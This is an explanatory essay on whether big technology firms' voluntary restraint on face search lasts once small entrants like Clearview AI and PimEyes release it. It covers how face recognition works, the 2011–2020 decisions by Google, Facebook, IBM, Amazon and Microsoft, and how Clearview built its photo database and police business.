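# Does voluntary restraint by leading firms survive when small entrants release the capability?

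## Face search and the possible effects of holding it back

Face search identifies a stranger by matching a photo of their face against a large collection of images. IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*, a summary of New York Times reporting for privacy professionals, describes tools that engineers at both companies had built years earlier and that could, by the engineers' account, identify anyone from their face. Neither company released them, but small firms with little money and few engineers released face search of their own. Clearview AI, a New York start-up, sold it to police, and PimEyes, a website, opened it to anyone. Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who exposed Clearview, said in a talk at the University of Virginia's law school that the big companies' caution had surprised her, since she did not think of them as particularly conservative about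 privacy. She said Clearview's edge was "ethical arbitrage", a willingness to release what others had not dared to. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft also stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to police in June 2020, but Clearview already had police customers by then. It is hard to tell whether the large companies' restraint did any good, partly because of the technology itself.

### How a face search works

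A face recognition program has three parts, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A detector finds the face in a photo, then turns, centres and shrinks it, often to a square of 112 by 112 pixels, too coarse to show skin pores. A feature extractor, now a neural network, converts those pixels into a list of numbers called a faceprint. Engineers call it a "template" or "embedding", and the National Academies object to "faceprint" because a fingerprint is an image and a faceprint is not, but the word is still common outside the field. A comparator takes two faceprints and returns a single number for how similar they are. To search a collection, the program usually compares the new faceprint with every stored one and lists the results from most to least similar.

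The second step is the hard one. No two photos of a person are identical, because the light, the angle, the expression and the person's age all vary, and the network has to produce similar numbers in spite of that. One influential solution came from three Google engineers, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*. Their network reduces a face to 128 numbers. They trained it on photos in threes: an "anchor" photo *a*, a second photo *p* of the same person, and a photo *n* of somebody else. Writing f(x) for the faceprint of photo x, training adjusts the network towards satisfying

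‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between matching numbers in the two lists. The condition requires two photos of one person to be closer together than photos of two different people by at least a margin α, which the engineers set at 0.2. They used between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people. They fixed every faceprint at length one, so the squared distance between any two ranges from 0, for identical faceprints, to 4. A cut-off of 1.1 correctly sorts all the sample pairs they show into "same person" and "different person".

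This example uses two numbers per face instead of 128 to keep the arithmetic short. A stranger's photo gives the faceprint (0.6, 0.8), and the collection holds two people, Ana at (0.8, 0.6) and Ben at (0.8, −0.6).

- Stranger to Ana: (0.6 − 0.8)² + (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08
- Stranger to Ben: (0.6 − 0.8)² + (0.8 + 0.6)² = 0.04 + 1.96 = 2.00

The program ranks Ana first and Ben second. With a threshold of 1.1 it returns Ana alone.

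Without Ana in the collection, the nearest face is Ben's, at 2.00. A program with the threshold correctly returns nothing, while a program without one puts Ben at the top of its list. The National Academies report that police searches usually run without a threshold, so the program returns a fixed number of candidates whether or not the person is in the collection, and an officer has to reject the wrong ones by eye. Adding people to the collection can also produce false matches. If Carla is added at (0, 1), her squared distance from the stranger is 0.40, well inside the threshold, though she is a different person. Larger collections contain more of these false matches, and an operator who tightens the threshold to exclude them will also lose some true matches.

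As a collection of faces grows, the closest false match becomes more similar to the face being searched for, but only slowly. The National Academies compare this to height. The tallest person in a crowd of 10,000 is taller than the tallest in a crowd of 1,000, but not by much. Search therefore remains workable with several hundred million faces, except that current programs cannot tell identical twins apart. It is also fast. One accurate program searches 12 million entries in a few tens of milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

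The best programs of 2023 found the right entry in 99.9 percent of searches of a mugshot collection of 12 million people. Those were posed photos taken under standard conditions, and accuracy falls sharply without them. When a US government test used one badly blurred photo, two programs ranked the right person 16th and 42nd out of 12 million, and the others did worse. Such a ranking might help an investigator with no other lead, but it could also bring suspicion on the people ranked above the right one, particularly because similarity scores are easy to misread. Each supplier has its own scale, and a score of 0.9 does not mean that the match is 90 percent certain.

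### The program and the photo collection

Unlocking a phone with one's face uses the same technology for a much narrower task, one-to-one verification. The phone compares the face in front of it with the one its owner stored, and unlocks only if they match. If a stranger picks up the phone, it stays locked without identifying them. Face search is one-to-many, comparing one face with a whole collection to find out whose it is. The two differ little technically. Schroff and colleagues verify a face by checking whether the distance between two faceprints falls below a threshold, and recognize a face by searching for the nearest stored faceprints.

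Face matching can name strangers because of the collection of photos it searches. The entries carry a name, a place or a web address, as the National Academies point out, and without such a label a match shows only that two photos are of the same person. The collection also determines who can be named. A mugshot file covers people the police have arrested, and a licence file covers a state's drivers. Hill told Hendrix (2023), in *Your Face Belongs to Us*, that police had mostly searched these two kinds of file before Clearview. Clearview gave them photos from the open web, which included children, foreigners and people who had never dealt with the police.

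The matching program and the photos can come from different sources. Hill said in the same interview that Clearview also sells a version without its photos, which customers can run on their own collections. Google's engineers published the design of a very good matching program in 2015, but the company offered the public no way to look up a stranger. So "holding back facial recognition" can mean several things. If a company stops selling its matching program to police, the photos remain on the web, and a rival that sells a program and photos together offers more than the company withdrew.

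### Forms of restraint

Voluntary restraint is a firm's choice to hold back a capability it has or could build, when no law requires it to do so. In the history of face search, this restraint took three main forms.

Withholding is the most complete form of restraint, in which the firm builds the capability but releases it to nobody outside. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, gave the standard example, face search, at a conference on 31 May 2011. Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* quotes him, with some suspicion, as saying, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it."

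Under customer refusal, a firm keeps selling the capability but not to a named class of buyer. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law on it "grounded in human rights" (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020). Smith added that Microsoft was not supplying any US police department at the time.

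Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* announced a pause in police use of the company's face recognition service, which Amazon hoped would give Congress time to write rules. Organisations that search for trafficking victims and missing children kept their access. The moratorium was both a time-limited pause and a customer refusal, so the forms of restraint overlap, and IBM's decision to leave the general-purpose face recognition business altogether fits none of them neatly. The differences still matter for judging what came of each, because a pause that ends on schedule has not failed in the way that a broken refusal has.

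The main dates are these:

- **2011.** Google engineers are working on an app to identify people's faces, according to CNN's *Google making app that would identify people's faces*. In May, Schmidt describes the technology as built and withheld.
- **2015.** Google engineers publish FaceNet.
- **December 2018.** Google's cloud business decides not to offer general-purpose facial recognition for the time being, as Biometric Update's *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges* reports.
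- **January 2020.** The New York Times exposes Clearview.
- **June 2020.** IBM tells Congress on the 8th that it has left the business, the subject of Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Amazon's pause follows on the 10th and Microsoft's refusal on the 11th.
- **2024.** The National Academies note that at least one online service lets anybody search a large gallery of faces from the web.
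- **June 2026.** WIRED finds unreleased face recognition code in the app for the smart glasses of Meta, Facebook's parent company, according to Horne (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*. Days later Meta takes the code out, as reported by Miller (2026), in *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app*.

### What restraint might change

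Restraint might delay the capability's general availability. It might also displace demand, moving it from the firm that holds back to one that does not. Or it might change norms or law, if other firms come to regard release as unacceptable or legislators take the refusals as a sign that rules are due. These effects can all happen at once. Displacement is the one that usually counts against restraint, since the buyer may end up with a less careful supplier. Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police* reports that Smith raised this worry while announcing Microsoft's own refusal, warning against leaving the market to less scrupulous companies.

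Nobody can read any of these effects straight off the dates. Each is a difference between what happened and what would have happened had the leading firms not held back, which is the counterfactual. For delay one can write it as a subtraction:

delay = date when the capability became generally available − date when it would have done so without the restraint

Only the date when face search became generally available is on record, not the date when it would have if Google had released it. Even the recorded date depends on whether "generally available" means available to police or to everybody. Google's restraint might have delayed face search by much less than the nine years between 2011 and 2020, depending on what Google would have released. The app that CNN described in 2011 would have identified only people who had ticked a box to allow it.

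Restraint by the leading firms could have delayed face search even if, as is often said, somebody was bound to release it. In May 2011 Schmidt said, "Some company, by the way, is going to cross that line," according to Newser's *Google* (2011). When Hendrix asked Hill whether another company would have come along if Clearview had not, she found it hard to say but thought someone probably would have. If both were right, restraint could not have kept face search off the market for good. But without Google's restraint, a far larger company might have released it years earlier, whereas removing only Clearview might have meant that a similar start-up released it a little later.

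Claims that restraint sent customers to other vendors need the same care. Microsoft had no US police departments as customers, so its refusal could have diverted only sales it would have made later. Not every police customer of Clearview counts as displaced, either. At UVA Law, Hill described a detective in Gainesville, Florida, with a stack of unsolved cases, who got repeated matches from Clearview where the state's own system had found nothing. She was reporting on this before June 2020, so the announcements that month cannot have sent the detective to Clearview. Google's earlier withholding conceivably did, but only if Google would otherwise have been selling to police by then, which is a large assumption.

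Norms and law pose an added problem, because restraint can influence them or result from them. Illinois has required companies to get people's consent before using their biometric data since 2008, before any of the events listed above. When Amazon announced its pause, it mentioned that Congress appeared ready to act, so a law was already in prospect when the company held back. Hill told Hendrix that she considers Clearview itself "a catalyzing event" for lawmakers. If she is right, some of the pressure for legislation came from the firm that broke the taboo, and the firms that had kept it should not get credit for that part.

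It is much easier to tell whether a firm's restraint lasted than whether it helped, because we can see whether the company still declines to sell without working out what would have happened otherwise. The two answers can differ. A firm could keep its word for ten years while its would-be customers bought the same capability elsewhere, or it could give up after one year, having held out just long enough for a legislature to pass a law. When a small entrant, meaning a new firm with few staff and little money, starts selling the capability, continued restraint by the large firm prevents less harm and loses it more sales, which is a reason to expect the restraint to end. Its ending would still matter, even with the tool already available. The app in which WIRED found Meta's code had been downloaded millions of times, according to Horne, and face search in the glasses of that many people would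 be a bigger change than a website that some of them might never hear of.

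## What Google, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft held back

In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew products that were more ordinary than the tools for naming strangers that Google and Facebook had withheld. Hill told Apple News that before Clearview, facial recognition vendors sold only the matching program, and customers had to supply the photos. A sheriff's office that lost Amazon's program could no longer use it to search its own mugshots, but Amazon had never sold it a way to look up anyone on the open web.

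### Google's face search and its 2018 promise

In March 2011 Hartmut Neven, Google's engineering director for image recognition, described to CNN a face recognition feature that his team was developing. A user would photograph someone who had opted in and see personal information about them. Google had not said what information would appear, but its profiles held names, phone numbers and email addresses. A spokesman gave no release date but said the feature might arrive as an update to an existing product, such as the image search engine Goggles.

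Neven also described a far more powerful version that would not have required people to opt in. Google already crawled the web to answer text searches, and it could use the same system to link public photos on Facebook, Flickr and similar sites to people's names. "That we could do today," he said. According to Neven, people asked for it all the time, but the work had often stalled because colleagues worried about how privacy advocates would react.

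Schmidt probably meant the web-wide version that May. In the middle of the month he said Google was "unlikely" to create a face database, but on the 31st he said Google had built the technology and withheld it. Both statements can be true if Google had a working matching program but had not filled a database with named faces, though Schmidt did not say so. Consumer Watchdog quotes him as adding that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop.

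Later that year, the Star Tribune reported, Schmidt told an audience at the University of Minnesota that the "high-quality" system would take pictures of a room and identify everybody in it. It had a 50 percent chance of identifying a person from a front-on shot if at least 13 pictures of that person were on the internet. (Search Engine Land quotes an earlier remark in which he put the number at 14.) The system would presumably have done worse with people who had turned away or who had few photos online.

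Schmidt gave no figure for how often the system attached the wrong name. A face search that correctly names half the people in a room is a very different product if it misnames the other half rather than leaving them unnamed. The system may well have been impressive for 2011, but at that accuracy it may not yet have been good enough to launch, which is a possible explanation for holding it back besides the ethical one.

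Google's next public commitment was narrower. Near the end of a December 2018 blog post, mostly about charitable uses of AI in Asia, Google said its cloud business had "chosen not to offer general-purpose facial recognition APIs" until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". An API lets a customer's software use the supplier's software, so the promise applied to a service for other businesses. Google went on using face recognition in its own products. Hill, in *A secretive startup's quest to end privacy through facial recognition*, mentions that Google's Nest home cameras recognize faces in other US states but not in Illinois, because of that state's biometric law.

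As IAPP pointed out, Kent Walker, the Google executive who wrote the post, did not specify which questions had to be answered. He also did not say whether police and military customers would be barred. Outsiders therefore could not tell when the condition had been met. Google could have started selling the service a year later and said, truthfully or not, that it had answered the questions.

### Facebook's phone on a baseball cap

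Facebook had less work to do than Google because its users had already uploaded photos and attached names to them. Business Insider's *Facebook built a facial recognition app that let employees identify people* describes an internal app from 2015 and 2016. When an employee pointed a phone at someone, the app identified the person from Facebook's collection of user identities.

Accounts differ on how many people Facebook's internal facial recognition app could recognize. Gizmodo's *Wow, Facebook Really Made a Facial Recognition App for Its Employees* reports that anonymous sources claimed one version, given enough data, could identify anyone on Facebook. The company confirmed that the app had existed but said it identified only employees and their friends. If the sources were right, Facebook had a face search covering more than a billion people rather than an office demonstration.

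In 2017 Facebook engineers fixed a smartphone to a baseball cap. When the wearer turned their head and the camera zoomed in on somebody, the phone could call out that person's name. Hill reported the demonstration in the New York Times in September 2023 and described it the same month on PBS's *Will Big Tech End Privacy As We Know It?* (2023). The demonstration shows that engineers could make the parts work together, but not how many faces the phone could recognize or how often it got one wrong.

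Facebook and Google did release a milder form of the technology to enormous numbers of people, suggesting friends' names for the photos a user uploaded. Hill told Apple News that the companies were careful to say it recognized only people the user already knew, while their internal versions grew powerful enough to identify strangers, as Clearview later did.

The public learned of both Facebook projects from journalists, years after the engineers had built them. A rival could not have followed Facebook's example without knowing of it. Google's restraint was public, since Schmidt himself announced it on stage in 2011. Even in 2021, IAPP reports, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, was speaking at an internal meeting when he called the ability to identify someone at a dinner party "hugely controversial". He said the company needed to debate wide access to it with the public.

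### The three announcements of June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police violence spread around the world. Critics of facial recognition had long warned that police would misuse it and that it made more mistakes with women and people of color. Between 8 and 11 June three of the largest technology companies changed their policies on facial recognition.

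IBM went first, announcing the end of its facial recognition products in a letter to Congress from its chief executive, Arvind Krishna. *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* (Bernoff, 2020) reproduces the letter, in which the announcement is one item in a set of proposals for racial justice reform. Krishna wrote that IBM opposed the use of any technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, including "facial recognition technology offered by other vendors" (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). However, IBM kept supporting clients who already used its products, according to *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* (ASIS International, 2020).

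The terms of the three announcements differed a good deal.

| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 8 June | 10 June | 11 June |
| **Product** | General-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | Rekognition, its facial recognition service | Facial recognition technology |
| **Buyers covered** | All new customers | Police | Police departments in the United States |
| **Exceptions** | Existing clients keep their support | Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, Marinus Analytics and similar organisations | None |
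| **End condition** | None | One year | A national law "grounded in human rights" |

Amazon's statement was a short blog post. Courthouse News (2020) reported that it was unclear whether "police" included federal law enforcement agencies, and that Amazon did not respond to questions about it. This mattered because Amazon had sold Rekognition to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations.

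Smith's pledge for Microsoft covered only police departments in the United States, so police abroad and private companies could still buy the software. He said Microsoft would review other uses but did not name them. The Los Angeles Times reported that an internal committee already decided which customers could have the software, but Microsoft would not publish the committee's criteria and gave only a few examples of contracts it had turned down. Outsiders could therefore check whether Microsoft sold to US police departments, but its other restrictions were much harder to check.

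After IBM and Amazon made their announcements in June 2020, critics called on Microsoft to follow them, according to Bekker (2020), in *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police*. Each announcement made it more awkward for the remaining companies to stay silent. The second and third firms were partly responding to the first, so the three announcements were not independent decisions to hold back.

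### What holding back cost

Microsoft gave up very little, because it had no US police customers to lose. It did forgo future sales that its product could have won. FedScoop reports that Microsoft's algorithms had come first or second, depending on the measure, in a 2018 review with entries from about 150 companies. Microsoft also faced some political risk. On 12 June Richard Grenell, a former acting director of national intelligence, wrote on Twitter that the government should bar the company from federal contracts. Losing those would have hurt Microsoft far more than losing police sales, but a former official's tweet was unlikely to bring that about.

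IBM's facial recognition business was small, and the company kept supporting existing clients, so it presumably did not lose the income from them at once. It mostly lost the chance to grow in a field where it had not been doing much.

Amazon is the only one of the three companies with known police users. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon had used Rekognition to match a face from a surveillance camera against its past mugshots, and showed reporters the result in 2019. Police in Orlando, Florida, had used it too. Amazon had defended such uses for years, so the pause was a public reversal, as Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* noted. The revenue at stake is not publicly known, but it was probably tiny compared with the rest of Amazon's cloud business. The pause could also have led to losses that are harder to measure, because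 customers who cannot rely on one service may hesitate to buy others from the same supplier.

The cost to Google and Facebook is the most uncertain. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University who studies facial recognition, thinks it was high. In *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines*, he told Allyn that the large companies had stayed out "even when there's so much money to be made on it", which he took as a sign of how harmful the technology is.

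It isn't clear that the companies saw that money at the time. Neven's example of someone who would choose to be findable was an actor in Los Angeles who wants everyone to recognize them, which is a small market. Shumita Basu, who interviewed Hill for Apple News, suggested that the companies did not really know who would buy a tool for naming strangers. Google and Facebook also had very profitable advertising businesses that face search might have put at risk. Hartzog's inference works only if the companies expected a large profit and refused it, and the public record does not establish that they did.

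### Why they held back

Neven and Schmidt both gave moral reasons. Neven said that women in particular were frightened by the idea that a man could photograph them in a bar and learn their address, and he thought people were "rightfully scared". Schmidt said the technology could be used in a "very bad way as well as a very good way". Hill, who has reported closely on these decisions, believes that both companies were worried about the downsides, and there is no good reason to think otherwise.

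But both men also spoke openly about the commercial side. Neven told CNN that an established company had to be far more careful than a "little startup that has nothing to lose". Google had just learned this from its Buzz social network, which had published the names of people whom Gmail users regularly wrote to. Google had agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle the resulting claims, and in the same week as the CNN interview, it agreed with the Federal Trade Commission to have its privacy procedures independently reviewed every two years.

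Schmidt made the same point in December 2014 at the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington. He said Google was so heavily criticized and scrutinized that releasing such a product by mistake "would be a real disaster to the company" (Hattem, 2014, *Google: We don't spy on you*). He was answering critics who accused Google of spying, and holding back face search had become useful to the company as evidence of good character.

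Fear of regulation and lawsuits also encouraged restraint. In 2011 Schmidt said that popularizing facial recognition might lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences, according to IAPP's *Schmidt: No Facial Recognition for Google* (2011). On this view, holding back one product protected others from regulation. Google was also concerned about the feature's own legal implications and required employees to agree on record before trying it. Hill told Hendrix that Facebook later paid $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over photo tagging. That feature identified users' friends, and a tool that named strangers without asking them would have been harder to defend.

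Outside pressure better explains the 2020 announcements. *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) notes that Amazon did not say why it acted when it did. The company's statement did not mention the protests. But pressure had been building since 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union revealed Amazon's sales to police. The ACLU led a coalition against those sales over the next two years, according to its own statement (ACLU, 2020), and Amazon's employees joined in. On 27 May, two weeks before the pause, shareholders voted on several proposals about Rekognition and other surveillance products, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Amazon had heard most of the arguments against police use well before June 2020 and had rejected them, so it probably changed course because the protests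 had made its position much harder to maintain.

Google had faced a similar campaign. In a letter about face surveillance that the ACLU published, a coalition reminded the company that its employees expected it to refuse to "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties".

Microsoft's motive is the most contested, because the company was lobbying for a law of its own design. Smith had spent two years urging legislators to regulate facial recognition. In March 2020 Washington, Microsoft's home state, passed a law requiring police to get a warrant except in emergencies and vendors to allow testing of their products. Smith offered it as a model for the country. In *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020), ACLU lawyer Matt Cagle said Microsoft should stop promoting state laws that would "legitimize and expand" police use. He called the companies'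 announcements welcome, "as little and as late as it may be".

Microsoft's refusal to sell the technology to police until Congress passes a suitable law can express a principle and also put pressure on Congress to pass one. If the law came, Microsoft could enter the police market with legal cover and a good reputation. The pledge was therefore compatible with wanting the business eventually, though that does not make Smith insincere.

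### Why cheap restraint proves little

A firm holds back when the value it places on doing so, *b*, is greater than the profit it gives up, *c*. That value includes conscience, reputation and the lawsuits the firm avoids. When *c* is close to zero, holding back shows only that *b* is greater than zero, which is true of almost any company that answers to its staff and the press.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one firm would give up as much as $1 million a year to stay out of police facial recognition, and another would give up as much as $100 million. While the business is worth $200,000 a year, both firms stay out, and they may publish identical statements about human rights. If the business grows to $20 million a year, the first firm returns and the second does not. Nobody could have predicted this from their statements, because both firms were willing to stay out when the business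 was small.

Microsoft and IBM had few or no sales to police in 2020. Their announcements that year are good evidence that a large company will give up such a market during a national outcry, but almost no evidence about whether it would give up a large and growing one. Amazon's pause is somewhat better evidence because it withdrew a service that people were using.

Amazon, the firm with known police users, made the shortest commitment, while Microsoft, which had none, set a condition that Congress might never meet. This also suggests that cost shaped the terms. But three firms are too few to settle the question, and Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021 (ACLU of Washington, 2021), when it could have let the year run out.

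Firms can also come to value restraint less. Hill thinks Google and Facebook "did not want to be the first companies to put that out there". Once a small entrant has gone first and taken most of the blame, that reason is much weaker. Legal risk remains, because a consent law applies to the second company as much as to the first, and a rich company is a more attractive target for a lawsuit. If Google and Facebook held back mainly to protect their reputations, their restraint should therefore have weakened after Clearview became public in 2020, whereas if they did so mainly because of the law, it should have continued wherever the law was strict.

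## How Clearview and PimEyes built what others withheld

Google and Facebook kept their face search tools in-house, but much of what a newcomer needed to build one was already public. Engineers at both companies had published their methods, and Facebook hosted many of the photos. When Clearview's founders started work in 2017, they could get most of what they needed for free. The founders were Hoan Ton-That, an Australian programmer known for Facebook quizzes and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people in photos, and Richard Schwartz, who had been an aide to Rudy Giuliani when he was mayor of New York.

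### The parts and what they cost

Facebook and Google published their face recognition methods for anyone to read free of charge. In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Tel Aviv University described DeepFace, a neural network trained on 4.4 million photos of about 4,000 Facebook users. On a standard test, it correctly judged whether two photos showed the same person 97.35 percent of the time, almost as often as people do. Google's FaceNet reached 99.63 percent on the same test a year later. Neither company released its trained network or its photos, but the papers explain the designs well enough for a competent engineer to try them.

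Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University soon used Google's paper to write a free program called OpenFace. The Next Web's *Watch this open-source program recognize faces in real time* (2015) reports that it needed only ten reference photos of a person. Its licence, included in a copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, lets anyone reuse the code and the trained network. Clearview's founders began with open-source software, according to an essay in Daily Maverick. "I was standing on the shoulders of giants," Ton-That told Hill.

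Training photos were a bigger problem. OpenFace's makers had about half a million, taken from public research collections, and their network got roughly 93 percent of the standard pairs right. Google's engineers had at least 200 times as many photos. Clearview could make up the difference with photos from the web, but these are messy. A page with a woman's name on it may show her sister, for example. Ton-That said in Biometric Update's *Clearview patent on method for scaling biometric training dataset gets US notice* that without careful sorting, more data can make a program worse. Clearview patented a way of cleaning the photos. Each version of its network picked out blurry or oddly angled pictures, which the company added to the training set for the next version.

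The photos to search through also came from the web. Hill told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that one of the earliest sources was the payment service Venmo. Venmo made users' transactions public by default, and its home page showed a scrolling feed of real ones, each with the user's photo and a link to their profile. Ton-That wrote a scraper, a program that automatically copies material from websites, and had it visit the page every few seconds, collecting millions of faces. Privacy campaigners had complained about Venmo's default for years, but they were worried about strangers reading the payments and had hardly thought about the photos.

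Clearview paid no licence fee for any of this, though the labour was not free. *Book Review*, Kolbe-Guyot's account of Hill's book, mentions numerous subcontractors who spent years gathering photos from LinkedIn, Flickr, Facebook and elsewhere. Their pay is not on record. Clearview also tried to buy some data. It spent nearly $1 million in an attempt to get hundreds of millions of arrest records, according to documents described in 404 Media's *Facial Recognition Company Clearview Attempted to Buy Social Security Numbers and Mugshots*.

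Facebook withheld its own face search while hosting photos that others could use to build one, and Hill thinks it could have done more to stop the scraping. Withholding a finished product does little to slow a rival who can still collect the data needed to build it.

Clearview's computing bill isn't public, but some of the demands were modest. Google's engineers trained FaceNet in 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a cluster of ordinary processors, and found that they could store a faceprint in 128 bytes without losing accuracy. At that size, the faceprints for 3 billion photos take up 384 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Downloading and storing the photos themselves would have cost much more.

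Hill's first article on the company, in January 2020, mentions two engineers, one to help write the scraper and another to perfect a matching program that drew on academic papers. Schwartz covered the early operating costs, according to BuzzFeed News. Outside investment followed, in amounts that were small compared with Google's budget. The Irish Times' *Clearview*, a reprint of New York Times reporting, puts the first round at about $1 million in July 2018, while Biometric Update's *Shadowy origin story has observers picking at Clearview AI* puts it at $1.4 million in 2017. One of the backers was Peter Thiel, who sat on Facebook's board. Another round came in 2019, which Biometric Update's *The promise and hazard of facial biometrics played out* puts at $7 million.

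Clearview's first working version probably cost no more than about $1 million plus whatever Schwartz put in, and the company had about 3 billion photos by the time it had raised roughly $8 million. Many start-ups could have raised that much.

### From Smartcheckr to free trials for police

Clearview began as Smartcheckr, which its founders registered in New York in February 2017. Kolbe-Guyot describes Smartcheckr as a background-checking tool that linked people's email addresses to their photos, social media accounts and political leanings. Hill told EFF that the tool was used early on to look for left-wing infiltrators among ticket buyers for the DeploraBall, a party for Donald Trump's inauguration, and that it flagged two people. The company later boasted of this in a pitch to the Hungarian government, offering to help keep out people connected with George Soros's foundations.

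A contractor also offered a white nationalist running for Congress Smartcheckr's services, including what the proposal called "extreme opposition research". Ton-That told BuzzFeed News that nobody had authorised the proposal and that the technology it described did not exist. By the time the proposal leaked in April 2018, the founders had registered Clearview AI in Delaware, and they dropped the Smartcheckr name.

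Clearview still had no clear idea who would pay for its system. It approached hotels, banks, retailers and property firms, and gave logins to rich people who might invest. One night in October 2018, John Catsimatidis, the billionaire owner of a New York grocery chain, saw his daughter come into a restaurant with a man he did not know. He had a waiter photograph the man, and Clearview identified him within seconds as a venture capitalist from San Francisco. The following summer, according to The Irish Times, Catsimatidis tried the system in one of his shops to spot known shoplifters who had been stealing Häagen-Dazs ice cream.

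Some people turned Clearview down. One investor who watched Ton-That identify people in the room did not invest and told BuzzFeed News, "We had clear ethical concerns." The taboo extended beyond the big technology firms, but Clearview needed only some investors to ignore it.

Clearview found the police market more or less by accident. A property company asked its security executive, a former New York police officer, to vet the app. He liked it and introduced the founders to his old colleagues, Hill told Hendrix. Clearview then approached individual officers rather than their departments. An officer could enter an email address on the company's site, or write to Ton-That, and start searching. Pixel Envy's *The Facial Recognition Pandora's Box Has Been Opened. Now What?* quotes Hill as later describing this free trial, open to anyone with a law enforcement email address, as Clearview's most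 effective sales tool at first.

The trial bypassed the usual purchasing process, in which a department compares suppliers and asks about accuracy and legality. Officers who liked the app could then press their superiors to pay for it. Hill recounted at UVA Law that when a Homeland Security investigator used it to help find a child abuser, the investigator's boss decided the agency had to subscribe.

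Clearview's service was also cheap. In September 2019 Atlanta's police paid $6,000 for three one-year licences, while rival bids included a $42,000 system from Veritone and one from the Japanese firm NEC at $75,000 a year. BuzzFeed News found a dozen police contracts with Clearview in a government spending database, including one for $10,000 with Gainesville, where a detective had been impressed by his free trial. Clearview claimed at the time that more than 600 agencies used its service but would not reveal how many paid. Unpaid use was also widespread. IAPP's *BuzzFeed News investigation reveals law enforcement use of Clearview AI* (2021) reports searches by more than 7,000 people at 1,803 agencies, often without their leaders' knowledge.

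### Seventy billion photos

In 2018 Clearview advertised a database of "millions (and soon billion)" of faces. By the time Hill learned of the company in late 2019, the figure was 3 billion. It passed 10 billion in 2021 (IAPP, *Clearview AI says deblur, mask removal tools aid police surveillance*) and 20 billion in March 2022 (Biometric Update, *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*). It was 40 billion in November 2023 and 50 billion in mid-2024 (Biometric Update, *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*), then more than 60 billion in February 2026 (ID Tech Wire, *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting*, 2026). The latest figure is more than 70 billion, from Biometric Update's company profile *Clearview AI*, which includes news up to September 2026.

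These are Clearview's own counts, and it has overpromised before. In December 2021 it told investors that it would have 100 billion photos within a year, enough to make "almost everyone in the world" identifiable (Harwell 2022, *Facial recognition firm Clearview AI tells investors it's seeking massive expansion beyond law enforcement*). By February 2026 it claimed only 60 billion. Hill told EFF that the company claimed to add 75 million images a day, but its growth from 50 billion in mid-2024 works out at about 16 million a day. Perhaps the easy sources had run out, or Clearview was discarding more duplicates.

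The number of images also doesn't show how many people are in them, since an actor may appear in thousands and a farmer in none. Clare Garvie, who studied police face recognition at Georgetown University, told BuzzFeed News that it was "a bit laughable" to suppose that every face online was tagged with the person's identity.

### PimEyes, for anyone with a card

PimEyes needed much the same parts as Clearview, but almost none of its costs are documented. Two programmers in Poland began it as a hobby in 2017. It later moved to a company in the Seychelles, and in December 2021 Giorgi Gobronidze, an academic in Georgia, bought it for an undisclosed sum. Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* traces the business to his home city of Tbilisi, an address in Dubai and apparent headquarters in Belize. Being spread across several countries makes the firm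 hard to sue.

When Hill first tried the site in 2020, it did not seem to work very well, and a suspiciously large share of its results were pornography. The German news site netzpolitik.org put the collection at about 900 million faces that summer. By the time of Hill's talk at UVA Law, the site searched 2.5 billion photos and worked much better. With her colleagues' permission, she uploaded a photo of one in a Covid mask and a photo of another in a hat and glasses, and it found both people. Michigan Public put the collection at nearly 3 billion images in 2025.

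Anyone can upload a face to PimEyes and see matching photos for free. Links to the pages where those photos appear cost $30 a month for up to 25 searches a day, or about four cents a search at full use. PimEyes tells customers to search only for themselves, but Hill found no technical measure enforcing this. She heard from one subscriber who used the site to find the real names of women in pornography, and then to check whether any of his female Facebook friends had naked photos online.

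PimEyes's collection is a small fraction of the size of Clearview's, but the service is much closer to what Schmidt and Neven feared in 2011, because anyone with a bank card can use it. Clearview's customers are now mostly police officers, who at least have superiors and rules to follow.

### Was it only ethical arbitrage?

In finance, arbitrage means profiting from a gap between two markets. Hill's phrase "ethical arbitrage" refers to the gap between what engineers can build and what established companies will sell. In a passage Kolbe-Guyot quotes from her book, Hill writes that Clearview had done something astounding, "but not for technological reasons".

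The history of the technology's components supports her view, as does an experiment described in her book. Two Swiss data journalists built their own face search tool from free software and photos they found online, which suggests that the science is no longer the obstacle.

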